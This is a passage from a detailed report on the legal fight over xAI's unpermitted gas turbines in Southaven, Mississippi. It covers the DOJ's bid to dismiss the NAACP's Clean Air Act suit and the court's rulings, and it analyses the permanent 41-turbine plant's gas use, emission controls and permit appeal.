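*DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the dispute over the word "mobile." xAI relies on the trailers that hold the turbines and on MDEQ's acceptance of them. The NAACP answers that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The size doesn't settle the question, though it makes the exemption look odd, because the manufacturers sell these turbines as mobile units and the federal definitions contain no weight limit. The NAACP's argument about the performance standard is stronger because it would also apply to a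 much lighter turbine.

The letter from MDEQ is xAI's best evidence of good faith, because the company asked the regulator before it installed anything and received written approval. The letter may help xAI more with the penalties than with the question of whether it needed permits. Under the Clean Air Act, a judge who sets a penalty must consider the violator's good-faith efforts to comply, but also how much the violator gained by not complying. Here the gain was about a year of computing that xAI could not otherwise have powered.

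In an October 12 brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, xAI argued that the injunction would severely harm its business and customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), xAI and MZX Tech wrote that under an injunction "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function." They predicted billions of dollars in losses and said the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They called the turbines "truly temporary," pointed to the retirement dates in the agreed order, and denied that the turbines had caused any breach of air quality standards.

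It is uncertain how far Grok would fail, because that depends on how much of its work could move to Colossus 1, which has its own permitted turbines and grid power. The company's two points are also slightly at odds. The turbines are temporary in the sense that each has a retirement date, but the company says it can't run its main product without them, and their replacement depends on a plant that is still under construction.

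### The federal government's attempt to end the case

On June 15, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to let it join the NAACP's lawsuit as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the case permanently (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). King (2026), in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*, reported that the department had never before argued in court that it could end citizen suits under environmental law.

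The department based its argument on the Act, which lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time." Someone who intervenes by right becomes a full party. A plaintiff can normally drop a case without the judge's approval until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The department therefore concluded that it could drop the whole case, including the NAACP's claims.

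The department supported this reading with the structure of the Act. Citizen suits are meant to supplement government enforcement, and the government can block one by diligently pursuing its own case. In *Gwaltney* (1987), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court warned against letting citizens seek penalties that the government had chosen to forgo. The department saw the same danger here because it had decided that neither a penalty nor a shutdown was in the public interest.

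The department's last argument was that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, also gives him the power to decide not to enforce a law. It argued that a private group collecting fines for the Treasury over the president's objection would be using that power without his control. The department asked the court to avoid this constitutional problem by reading a right of dismissal into the Act.

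The False Claims Act, which the department itself cites, provides a fairly strong argument against the department's position. That law lets private people sue over fraud against the government, and it expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases. The Clean Air Act has no such provision, which suggests that Congress knew how to create this power and did not do so here. The department replies that fraud suits date back to the country's founding, while citizen suits over pollution do not. It also points out that whistleblowers bring fraud suits in the government's name, but that difference helps explain why the Clean Air Act lacks the same power, since the NAACP is suing in its own name.

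A declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, accompanied the motion. He called the continued operation of Grok "a matter of paramount national security" and wrote that Grok was one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical work on both Secret and Top Secret networks. He said Grok had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a military operation called Epic Fury. He warned that many of the military's tools would suffer severely if limits on energy or computing prevented it from deploying and upgrading its version of Grok.

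The declaration supports the claim that the military uses and values Grok. It is weaker evidence about the turbines, because the passages the department relied on do not show that military work needs power from Stanton Road in particular. The department also argued that the court did not need to examine these reasons, since a party with an absolute right to dismiss a case needs no reason. The declaration therefore mattered more to the public argument, and later to the dispute over an injunction, than to the legal claim.

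The department noted that Mississippi considered the turbines exempt, but argued that the government could end the case even if there had been a violation. The department thus avoided having to prove that the turbines were exempt, which would have been awkward for EPA because its January rule treated temporary turbines as stationary.

Mississippi sided with the company in a letter attached to the motion. The state wrote that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" and upset the division of work between states and the federal government. Governor Reeves urged the judge to "protect these vital state and national interests" and cited xAI's $20 billion investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

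The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the department was claiming a veto over a procedure that communities had used for more than 50 years. In *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, Earthjustice said the government wanted to let xAI break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so." According to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026), the NAACP told the court in July that Congress had authorized private suits and that no court had ruled otherwise.

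The Justice Department apparently made a mistake by filing its motion in the name of the United States alone, because the Act gives the right to intervene to "the Administrator." Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, reported on July 8 that the department had added EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to its request, probably to correct this.

By October the court had not ruled in writing on intervention. According to xAI's brief, Brown had said she intended to deny intervention and go ahead with proceedings that month, including the injunction hearing. The government treated the delay as a "constructive denial," appealed to the Fifth Circuit and asked it to pause the case. xAI supported that request in its October 12 brief.

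Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, notes that the decision left open whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act.

Four days later, the United States filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit can't continue over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). The government had to file something because the court had told EPA to submit a formal pleading. But the pleading repeats the theory that Brown had just rejected, and its main use may be to preserve the argument for an appeal.

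### The ruling of October 30

Brown denied the company's own motion to dismiss on October 30, rejecting all three of its arguments. She held that the NAACP has "statutory standing," meaning the Clean Air Act gives it the right to bring these claims. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) also highlights this holding.

Brown wrote that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP." This contradicts Whitlock's letter and the agreed order. Because Brown was interpreting the state's own implementation plan, the company can't treat her conclusion as a federal rule that leaves the state exemption intact. The motion failed despite MDEQ's reading and the state's public support for xAI.

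The constitutional argument also failed. According to Bot Mutiny, Brown reasoned that citizens who sue in their own name, for penalties that redress harm to themselves, "are not exercising the federal government's executive power." She also rejected a related claim that Congress had unlawfully handed government power to a private group. Her reasoning depends on the idea that a fine paid to the Treasury can help the person who sues by discouraging further pollution. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in *Laidlaw*. The Justice Department concedes that *Laidlaw* binds the district court but has reserved the right to argue on appeal that it was wrong.

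Some reports of the ruling quoted a claim by SELC that xAI had run at least 35 turbines without permits. That figure matches the number of turbines used earlier at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The Southaven complaint concerns 27 turbines.

Brown denied the motion to dismiss because the lawsuit could succeed if the facts in the complaint are true. She did not decide whether they are true or whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act. She also did not penalize the company or order it to stop any turbines or apply for a permit. The NAACP still has to prove how much the turbines could emit, how long the alleged violations lasted and how they affect its members.

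Brown's ruling lets the case continue, but it also answers whether the turbines are mobile sources, which is mostly a question of law. The company would struggle to win on that defense at trial unless she changed her mind or a higher court overruled her. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the company. Its consultant gave MDEQ the emission rates that the NAACP used in its calculations, and MZX Tech supplied the arrival dates in the agreed order. The NAACP therefore has a good chance of proving at least some violations if the ruling survives.

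The citizen suit against xAI may not survive. The Fifth Circuit has been divided over such suits, as the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in its June memorandum. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges joined an opinion that raised concerns about private groups taking over the executive's role. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the federal government supported that lawsuit, whereas it opposes the one against xAI. King also reported that some Supreme Court justices might be receptive to the government's theory.

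### The case in December 2026

The lawsuit remains before Brown. The August date for the injunction hearing passed while the parties argued over the government's role, and the request for an injunction was still pending when xAI wrote to the Fifth Circuit in October. In late November, the latest event on Earthjustice's case page was the October 30 ruling, and the page listed neither an injunction nor a trial date.

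xAI can't automatically appeal the October 30 decision, because a denied motion to dismiss does not end a case. It would need special permission or would have to wait for a later order. If Brown grants the injunction, the company can appeal at once, and the Fifth Circuit could then consider the permit question along with it. The government's October appeal has probably lost much of its purpose, since its complaint was that Brown had kept the government out and she has now let it in. It could still ask the higher court to recognize a right to dismiss the case.

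MDEQ is not a defendant, and the October ruling does not order it to withdraw Whitlock's letter or enforce the permit rules. The agreed order between the state and the company also remains in effect. For now, the state therefore treats the turbines as exempt under a plan that a federal judge has interpreted as not exempting them.

Delay helps the company with the injunction, because an order to shut down the turbines matters less as their retirement dates pass. The claim for penalties could survive the turbines' retirement, because the Clean Air Act also allows suits over repeated past violations. The original complaint covers only the first 27 turbines, but the later ones also came on trailers without air permits, and Brown's reading of "mobile source" seems to apply to them too.

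## The permanent plant of 41 turbines and its gas supply

While the lawsuit over the temporary turbines continues, MZX Tech is building their replacement on the same land. The permanent plant is one power station with 41 fairly small generators. The state's notice of the permit hearing lists 17 Solar PGM-130s, 16 Solar Titan 350s and eight ProEnergy 6000PEs, with a combined continuous capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, according to *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*, from Desoto County News. (ProEnergy calls its model the PE6000.)

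### How the ratings add up

Solar Turbines supplies 33 of the 41 turbines and also made the 14 smallest temporary units. Its PGM-130 is a fixed package containing a Titan 130, the same turbine used in the trailer-mounted SMT-130, so the nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW in the agreed order should be a good guide to both. Solar rates its largest model, the Titan 350, at about 38 MW. Particle.news' *Data Centers Turn to Repurposed Jet Engines for Temporary Power* gives about 48 MW for the PE6000. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Air power* (2026) gives the same figure for modified jet engines at data centers in Texas.

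| Model | Units | Rating each (MW) | Total (MW) | Share of plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar PGM-130 | 17 | 16.48 | 280 | 22% |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | about 38 | 608 | 48% |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | about 48 | 384 | 30% |
| All | 41 | | 1,272 | 100% |

The total is 6 percent more than 1,200 MW. Some gap is normal, because manufacturers rate their turbines for mild temperatures at sea level, and the emission controls and the plant's own equipment use part of the output. The smallest turbines may account for most of the gap. The agreed order puts the expected output of each SMT-130 in Southaven at only 13 MW, and if the fixed version produces no more than that, the plant's total falls to 1,213 MW.

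### How ProEnergy turns an aircraft engine into a generator

The eight PE6000s have received most of the press attention, although they make up less than a third of the plant. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, builds them around the core of the General Electric CF6-80C2, an engine widely used on the Boeing 747.

On an aircraft, the engine's core, where the fuel burns, sends much of its power to the large fan at the front, which produces most of the thrust. A power station needs the engine to turn a shaft instead. ProEnergy takes the core apart, inspects and overhauls it, and adds a new power turbine, a generator and a control system, according to *退役飞机发动机，被马斯克“返聘”了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Gas leaving the core spins the power turbine, which drives the generator. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* adds that the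 conversion includes expanded turbine sections and new mounting structures. The engine must also burn natural gas instead of jet fuel.

The finished unit starts in five minutes and, according to Particle.news, can be replaced in 72 hours. Quick replacement matters more for a data center than for a plant that runs only when demand is high, because the computers may need power around the clock.

The basic design has a long record. GE Vernova's LM6000 uses technology from the same aircraft engine as ProEnergy's PE6000. GE Vernova has sold more than 1,500 LM6000s, which have run for about 60 million hours in total, 凤凰网 reports. But it builds them new, while ProEnergy reuses old cores. ProEnergy also has a shorter record, having completed 75 PE6000s since 2020, with another 52 in assembly or on order at the time of Particle.news's report.

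ProEnergy supplied xAI's units, so xAI probably bought finished machines. Some coverage makes the process sound cruder than it is. The headline of SEJ's *Old, Polluting Jet Engines Are Being Scavenged to Power Data Centers* (2026), which relays a New York Times story, evokes the aircraft graveyards of Arizona. *xAI's Jet Engine-Powered Data Center Has Experts Raising The Alarm* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes "makeshift generators" and companies such as xAI picking through those graveyards. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that ProEnergy now makes more of the components from scratch, so it is uncertain how much of the eight Southaven units has ever flown.

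ProEnergy said it had sold 21 turbines for two data center projects, to provide "bridging" power for five to seven years until the grid could take over. xAI's eight ProEnergy turbines and the 13 ordered by Crusoe, a data center developer, also add up to 21. The match could be a coincidence, but if Southaven is one of the two projects, ProEnergy has described its turbines there as bridging power, while the state and MZX Tech call them the permanent power source.

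### Why the company chose small turbines

Speed was probably the main reason. Buyers of new turbines from the original manufacturers typically wait three to five years, according to Particle.news. High demand is pushing some of Mitsubishi Power's deliveries out to 2031, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Ukrainian article *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни* (Сизов, 2026). The article also quotes Audun Martinsen, an analyst at Rystad Energy, who told the Times that converted jet engines let a company start up a data center within 24 months. In northern Virginia, by comparison, a new 100 MW grid connection takes about seven years.

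Besides gas turbines, a combined-cycle plant needs boilers, a steam turbine and a way to cool the steam. Builders can sometimes run the gas turbines before the rest is ready, but the plant reaches full output only when everything is finished. At Stanton Road, each turbine can start supplying power as soon as the company has installed and tested it.

Permits also caused delays, and the plant's location helped with these. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industry, credits xAI with a new way of choosing sites, which is to build at the border of two states to raise the chance of getting an early permit from one of them. In its account, Mississippi's cooperation made up for Tennessee's slowness. This explains the plant's location better than it explains the choice of turbines.

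Small units also limit how much output the plant loses when one breaks down. A combined-cycle plant of this size might have two large gas turbines feeding one steam turbine, so a fault in one gas turbine could remove about half of the output. A fault in one PE6000 would remove about 4 percent, and in one PGM-130 a little over 1 percent. But if the company needs the full 1,200 MW, it has little in reserve. The turbines' combined rating is only 72 MW higher, equal to one and a half PE6000s, and heat on a hot afternoon could reduce their output by that much.

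The company seems to have chosen three models because turbines were scarce, rather than because the mix was technically best. A single model would require fewer kinds of spare parts and less staff training, but buying from two makers could get the company more turbines sooner. It was also competing with many other buyers. GE Vernova's orders for aeroderivative and smaller gas units rose by about a third in the first three quarters of 2025, TechSpot reports.

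### How much gas the plant will burn

xAI's permit application gives the plant's potential greenhouse gas emissions as more than 6 million tons a year, as Floodlight reported in March. Nearly all of that is carbon dioxide from burning gas, so the figure can be used to estimate the fuel. Gas companies measure fuel energy in British thermal units (Btu), and burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide.

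1. Six million US tons is 12 billion pounds. Dividing by 117 gives about 103 million million-Btu of gas a year.
2. That is about 281,000 million-Btu a day. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains roughly 1,037 Btu, so the plant would burn about 0.27 billion cubic feet a day.
3. A 1,200 MW plant running at full output all year generates 10.5 million megawatt-hours. Each megawatt-hour would therefore take about 9.8 million Btu of gas.

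The daily volume is roughly 0.3 percent of all the natural gas used in the United States.

The last step also implies that the plant would turn about 35 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, since a megawatt-hour contains 3.41 million Btu. Turbine makers usually quote higher efficiencies because they leave out the heat carried off by water vapor in the exhaust. By their method, the plant's efficiency would be about 39 percent, as expected for simple-cycle turbines of these sizes.

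The efficiency estimate of 35 percent is approximate. "More than 6 million tons" is a rounded figure, and at 6.4 million tons the efficiency would be 33 percent. If the plant could run continuously at its full rated 1,272 MW, 6 million tons would imply 37 percent. The application's total may also include other gases, such as methane, counted as carbon dioxide equivalent, but these add very little in a gas turbine's exhaust. The permit application describes what the plant could emit, and Floodlight's figure assumes continuous operation, so annual gas use will be lower if the turbines stop for maintenance or run below full output.

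The turbines lose energy mainly as waste heat. A combined-cycle plant would reuse that heat to generate 50 percent more electricity from the same gas, by TVA's figure, and would need about 6.5 million Btu per megawatt-hour. It could produce the same electricity with a third less gas and emit about 2 million fewer tons of carbon dioxide a year. Daniel Cohan, an engineering professor at Rice University, said in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that with its "quick and dirty approach" the company was burning more gas and contributing more to climate change "than it needs to be." He was talking about the portable turbines, but the permanent ones waste heat in the same way.

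The financial case strongly favors the less efficient turbines if they can start running sooner. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million Btu, the extra gas would cost about $137 million a year, or $4.1 billion over 30 years. Data centers using 1,200 MW bring in $1 billion a month at the low end of Cleanview's estimate for the industry. A combined-cycle plant that opened five months later would have cost the company more in lost revenue than it saved on gas in 30 years. The true break-even delay may be longer than five months, because lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue and the price of gas could rise, but it would still be much shorter than a wait of several years for large turbines. This calculation leaves out the cost of the additional emissions, which the company does not pay.

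The company could in principle add boilers and steam turbines later, but the present design doesn't seem to prepare for that. Desoto County News reports that the design has no cooling towers, though a steam plant can also use air cooling.

### Where the gas comes from

The gas must arrive by pipeline. A tanker truck carries a little over 0.8 million cubic feet of gas in liquefied form, so supplying the plant by truck would take more than 300 deliveries a day.

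Desoto County News reports that the fuel is natural gas but doesn't name the pipeline or supplier. It also doesn't mention a new lateral, the branch line that connects a large customer to a main pipeline.

The site's history suggests that the company did not have to build a gas supply from nothing. Duke's old 640 MW station ran on gas, and the temporary turbines have burned gas there since August 2025. If the temporary turbines used as much gas per megawatt-hour as the permanent plant, running them all at their full expected output of 1,702 MW would take about 0.38 billion cubic feet a day, well above what the permanent plant needs. A connection that could supply all the temporary turbines at once would therefore be large enough for the permanent plant. But the company may never have run all 69 together, so the connection's capacity is unproven.

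Demand for gas may peak in early 2027, while the permanent plant is being finished. If the company ran the 42 temporary turbines still allowed then alongside all 41 permanent turbines, the site would need roughly 0.54 billion cubic feet of gas a day.

The project description in Desoto County News mentions only natural gas, with no backup fuel. Some gas turbines can switch to diesel or another liquid fuel when the gas supply fails. With 41 turbines, the plant can keep running if one has a mechanical fault, but a loss of gas pressure could stop them all. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas cut gas supplies to many power stations at the same time.

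The plant will also not have "black-start" engines, which are small generators, often diesel, that let a power station start up without outside electricity. Without them, the Stanton Road plant would need another source of power, such as the grid, batteries or a turbine that is still running, to restart after a complete shutdown.

### Construction so far

The company intended to build the permanent plant from the beginning. By early August 2025, MZX Tech had sent MDEQ air pollution modeling for it, according to a Daily Memphian report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. MDEQ approved the site's coverage under a general construction permit on October 10, five months before the Permit Board voted on the turbines. That coverage runs to January 31, 2027, which is probably when the general permit expires, not when the plant is due to be finished.

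Oladimeji (2026) reported that, after the vote in March 2026, xAI welcomed a permit "unlocking 1.2GW of self-generating power capacity." The company intended the plant to supply both its Southaven data center and Colossus 2.

MDEQ told Scientific American that at least 27 of the 41 turbines were under construction by July. "Under construction" could mean anything from a foundation to a turbine awaiting its first start, and work may not have begun on up to 14 turbines.

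The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality recorded the supply delays in the agreed order at the end of that month, but did not specify which models were late, how many turbines were affected, or how long the delays were. The company presumably expected to have enough permanent turbines by December 31 to replace the 13 SMT-130s it was keeping until then, which total 169 MW. That would take only four PE6000s or five Titan 350s, so the date is little indication of when the whole plant will be ready.

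In early November, the Times reported from state permits and satellite images that xAI had installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi, according to Сизов. The permit covers the same number of PE6000s. Their combined rating of 384 MW is more than the expected output of the 11 temporary turbines that SpaceXAI shut down in August.

It is less certain whether all eight are generating power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* says the company "is using" them, but a satellite photograph can show that a turbine is in place without showing that it has passed its tests or is supplying a data center. As of early December 2026, the evidence best supports the conclusion that the company has installed the eight PE6000s and that an unknown number of the 33 Solar turbines are still unfinished. Any continuing supply problems probably involve the Solar turbines.

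Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI plans to clear the site of mobile turbines by July 2027. This implies that the permanent plant should be finished, or nearly so, by then, but the agreed order sets no deadline for completing it.

### Cost and ownership

Small gas-fired plants commonly cost $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, so a 1,200 MW plant would cost $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The real figure could be higher, since xAI was buying in a hurry during a turbine shortage. The governor's figure of more than $20 billion for xAI's investment in Southaven does not include a separate cost for the power plant.

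According to Scientific American, SpaceX's filing for its stock market debut shows that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. One or two months of those payments would equal the estimated cost of the plant, before SpaceX's other expenses.

SpaceX may not be paying for all the turbines itself. In 2025, xAI formed a joint venture with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies mobile power equipment. Solaris buys machines from Solar Turbines but is otherwise unconnected to it. The venture, Stateline Power Solutions, planned to provide up to 900 MW for Colossus 2, according to a securities filing described in 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site*. In April 2026, Solaris told investors that the venture was still "under development," MarketBeat reported.

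The 33 Solar turbines in the permanent plant have a combined rating of 888 MW, close to the venture's 900 MW. The most likely explanation is that the venture is providing those turbines and the eight from ProEnergy are a separate purchase. Neither company has confirmed this in the statements quoted by 512 Pixels and MarketBeat, and the venture's total could also include some of the temporary turbines. If that explanation is right, Solaris shares the cost of about 70 percent of the plant's capacity, and SpaceX's own accounts would not show the full price even if they listed the plant separately. Either way, MZX Tech would remain responsible to the state because it holds the permit.

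## The construction permit for the permanent turbines and the challenge to it

MZX Tech is building the permanent plant under a PSD permit, a kind of permit it never had for the temporary turbines. The Permit Board approved the permit on March 10, 2026, 53 days after MDEQ published a draft. Three groups appealed in April, and in November the board heard the appeal and upheld its own decision. Opponents say the permit relies on a faulty account of the air around Southaven, where they say ozone levels are already too high.

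### Why the plant needed the permit

Once a plant's potential emissions of one pollutant reach the PSD threshold of 250 tons a year, the regulator must also review every other pollutant above a lower "significant" level. That level is 100 tons a year for carbon monoxide, 40 each for NOx and volatile organic compounds (VOCs, here mostly unburned or partly burned fuel), and 10 for fine particles.

The draft permit described a plant of up to 1,240 MW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026). According to the application, the plant could emit more than 1,300 tons a year of the main health-related pollutants combined.

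NOx alone would almost certainly take the plant over the threshold of 250 tons a year. If the turbines burn about 103 trillion Btu of gas a year, each part per million (ppm) of NOx in their exhaust adds about 190 tons a year, by the standard conversion for natural gas. To stay under the threshold, the 41 turbines would have to average no more than about 1.3 ppm, and regulators rarely require less than 2 ppm. The company could have avoided PSD review only by building a much smaller plant.

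### Choosing the controls

BACT is an emission limit, despite its name. The Clean Air Act defines it as the greatest reduction that the regulator finds achievable for a particular plant after considering energy use, environmental side effects and cost. Most states use a "top-down" method that EPA recommends:

1. List every control available for the type of turbine.
2. Remove those that would not work on it.
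3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Start with the most effective, and move down the list only if its cost or side effects justify doing so.
5. Turn the chosen control into an enforceable limit, such as a concentration in the exhaust.

This method compares equipment for the plant that the applicant wants to build. EPA does not normally expect a state to require a different kind of plant, so a BACT review was unlikely to require a more efficient combined-cycle station instead of the 41 simple-cycle turbines.

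A gas turbine can use three main pollution controls. Dry low-NOx burners mix the fuel with extra air before it burns, so the flame stays cooler and less NOx forms. In SCR, the operator injects ammonia into the exhaust, where it reacts with NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. An oxidation catalyst converts carbon monoxide and some VOCs into carbon dioxide and water.

The power company PowerSouth proposed all three for a 454 MW simple-cycle turbine in Alabama, and the state's environmental regulator reviewed the project under the same federal program (ADEM, 2026). One large turbine is an imperfect comparison for 41 small ones, but the project shows that a new simple-cycle plant can use SCR, even though its exhaust is hotter than a combined-cycle plant's.

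The permit requires "various control technologies" at Stanton Road, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. xAI's Brent Mayo told the board that the company had "advanced emission controls on all of our turbines."

The application's figures support that description for the permanent plant. If all 1,300 tons were NOx, the turbines would average a little under 7 ppm, and the true average must be lower because the total includes other pollutants. Turbines of these sizes usually emit about 9 to 25 ppm without SCR, so the figures are almost certainly based on using SCR, or something equally effective, on most of them. At 2.5 ppm, a common limit for turbines with SCR, the plant would emit about 475 tons of NOx a year.

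That estimate comes from annual totals, and the permit's limits for each model may differ. MDEQ's public register, *enSearch Online*, has a copy of the site's general construction coverage but not of PSD permit 0680-00119. Its latest entry for the application is the start of public comment on January 16. The Mississippi Free Press and Mississippi Today reports on the vote also give no limits for the PGM-130, Titan 350 or PE6000.

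Mayo also claimed that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law." This is difficult to test because the law sets no fixed number for BACT. It requires the best limit that a plant can reasonably achieve, so even a strict limit may only meet the legal requirement. Better evidence for the claim would be limits well below those in other recent permits for similar turbines, or controls that the company added after MDEQ had finished its BACT analysis.

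### The 25 percent higher limit for the converted engines

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the permits for xAI's eight converted jet engines allow "a 25% higher limit" for volatile organic compounds (VOCs). The story draws on the New York Times, and there are two possible explanations for its wording.

MDEQ probably gave the PE6000s a VOC limit a quarter higher than the limit for the Solar turbines. Regulators set BACT for each type of equipment, so different limits for different models are normal. Many aircraft-derived turbines reduce NOx by injecting water into the flame. The water cools the flame but can also leave more of the fuel partly burned, which would explain a higher VOC limit.

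The other explanation is that MDEQ raised the limit after the March vote, perhaps because the turbines could not meet the original one. MDEQ would have had to modify the permit to do that, and loosening a BACT limit would probably have required another round of public comment. The known record contains no sign of such a change. In November the board upheld a permit for all 41 turbines, the same number as in March. So the higher limit was probably in the permit from the beginning.

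The effect on the plant's total VOC emissions would be small in either case. The PE6000s make up about 30 percent of the plant's capacity, so if the Solar turbines' limit applied to everything else, a 25 percent higher limit for the PE6000s would raise permitted VOC emissions by about 7.5 percent. But VOCs help form ozone, so even a small increase is relevant to the dispute over the area's air.

### Modelling the air around the plant

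A plant with excellent pollution controls can still fail PSD review if it would make the surrounding air too dirty. The applicant enters the emission rates, stack height, exhaust temperature and several years of local weather data into a computer model, which estimates the highest pollutant concentrations at hundreds or thousands of points around the site.

If the plant's own contribution is above a small "significant impact level," the applicant adds pollution from other nearby sources and the background level measured by air monitors. The total must stay below the national standard. For some pollutants, a second limit, called a PSD increment, restricts how much new sources may worsen the air, even where it is still well within the standard.

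| Pollutant | Averaging time | National standard (µg/m³) | PSD increment (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1 hour | 188 | none |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1 year | 100 | 25 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 24 hours | 35 | 9 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 1 year | 9 | 4 |
| Carbon monoxide | 8 hours | 10,000 | none |
| Ozone | 8 hours | 137 (70 parts per billion) | none |

Carbon monoxide is rarely a problem for a modern gas plant. Fine particles are harder, because EPA lowered the annual standard from 12 to 9 micrograms in 2024 and the background level in many cities is already close to that. (EPA asked a court in November 2025 to cancel the change.)

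Jaricus Whitlock, MDEQ's air chief, told the board that the modelling showed the area would stay within the national standards. He said the analysis was "thoroughly scrutinized by both MDEQ air modeling staff and EPA Region 4," the federal office for the Southeast (Rozier, 2026). The groups that appealed object that MDEQ relied largely on xAI's own modelling. Both accounts can be true, because in PSD cases the applicant normally does the modelling and the regulator checks it. Who did the modelling therefore matters less than whether the check caught any errors.

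The challengers specifically object that the company's analysis left out or understated pollution from the plant and from other emitters nearby. The nearest other emitters were on the same land as the plant.

### The turbines the draft left out

When MDEQ published the draft in January, 27 temporary turbines were already at Stanton Road. In a comment letter of February 17, the NAACP (2026) objected that the draft left them out of its emission estimates and did not require BACT for them. The NAACP asked the board to stop the temporary turbines, withdraw the draft and start again with every turbine on the site included. The board probably could not stop them, because it votes on permits, while the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality issues enforcement orders.

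The omission followed from MDEQ's earlier decision. In July 2025, Whitlock called the permanent plant a "separate standalone" project and exempted the trailers from permits. He kept that position after EPA's January 2026 turbine rule. In a February interview with Mississippi Free Press (2026), he said that some federal rules "outright mandate" an air permit but that MDEQ had found "no such language" in the turbine rule.

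MDEQ has a reasonable practical argument for leaving the trailers out of the model. The permanent plant will replace them, so a model that included both the trailers and the finished plant would describe a situation that should be temporary.

But the permanent and temporary turbines will overlap. The eight PE6000s were in place by early November 2026, and the agreed order lets 42 temporary turbines run until late March 2027. A model of the 41 turbines alone could be accurate for the finished plant and still underestimate pollution during the overlap. The fleet also grew from 27 to 69 after the comment period closed, so the omission matters more than it did when the NAACP raised it.

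Judge Brown's October ruling in the federal lawsuit strengthened the objection. PSD rules generally treat equipment under common control on one site as a single source. If the trailers are stationary, as her reading of the state plan implies, they are hard to treat as a separate source from a permanent plant with the same owner and address.

The NAACP also argued that the draft underestimated emissions of fine particles and formaldehyde. Federal law regulates formaldehyde, a carcinogen, under a separate program that classifies a plant as a major source at 10 tons a year. Based on EPA's general emission factor for gas turbines, this plant would emit about 37 tons a year without controls, so its catalysts would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the formaldehyde to stay below 10 tons. An underestimate could therefore change which rules apply to the plant.

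The comment letter mistakenly cites a health profile of DeSoto County, Florida, to support a statement about health in DeSoto County, Mississippi. This weakens its passage on local health but does not affect its argument about the missing turbines.

### Ozone and the missing offsets

The groups' other main objection is about ozone, the chief ingredient of smog. Ozone forms when NOx and VOCs react in sunlight, often many miles downwind, so applicants estimate it separately from the pollutants that turbines emit directly.

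PSD permits are for areas that EPA designates as meeting an air quality standard. In an area designated as failing the standard, a major new source must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, with little regard to cost, and obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters nearby. MDEQ handled the Stanton Road plant under the PSD rules and did not require offsets.

The NAACP (2026) and its partners say in their appeal announcement that the Memphis metropolitan area, which includes Southaven, is failing the federal smog standard, and that MDEQ's rules therefore required offsets.

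Whitlock's statement that the area would remain in compliance seems to contradict this, but the two sides may be using different tests. EPA's formal designations can lag behind monitor readings by years, so an area can formally be in compliance while its monitors record too much ozone. Federal rules partly address this by prohibiting a major new source from causing or contributing to a violation, even in an area that formally meets the standard. Offsets are one way to cancel the source's contribution.

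A regulator can still disregard a plant's contribution if it is small enough, and EPA has suggested one part per billion as the usual cutoff for ozone. If the plant would add less than that at a monitor where ozone exceeds the standard, MDEQ could argue that the plant does not "contribute" in the legal sense. If it would add more, MDEQ would have trouble defending a permit without offsets.

This is probably the groups' best legal argument if Mississippi's rule reads as they describe it. They might be able to win using only the monitor readings and the text of the rule, without redoing the company's modelling. Winning would not necessarily stop the plant, since the company could pay for emission cuts elsewhere and keep running all 41 turbines.

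### From the draft to the vote

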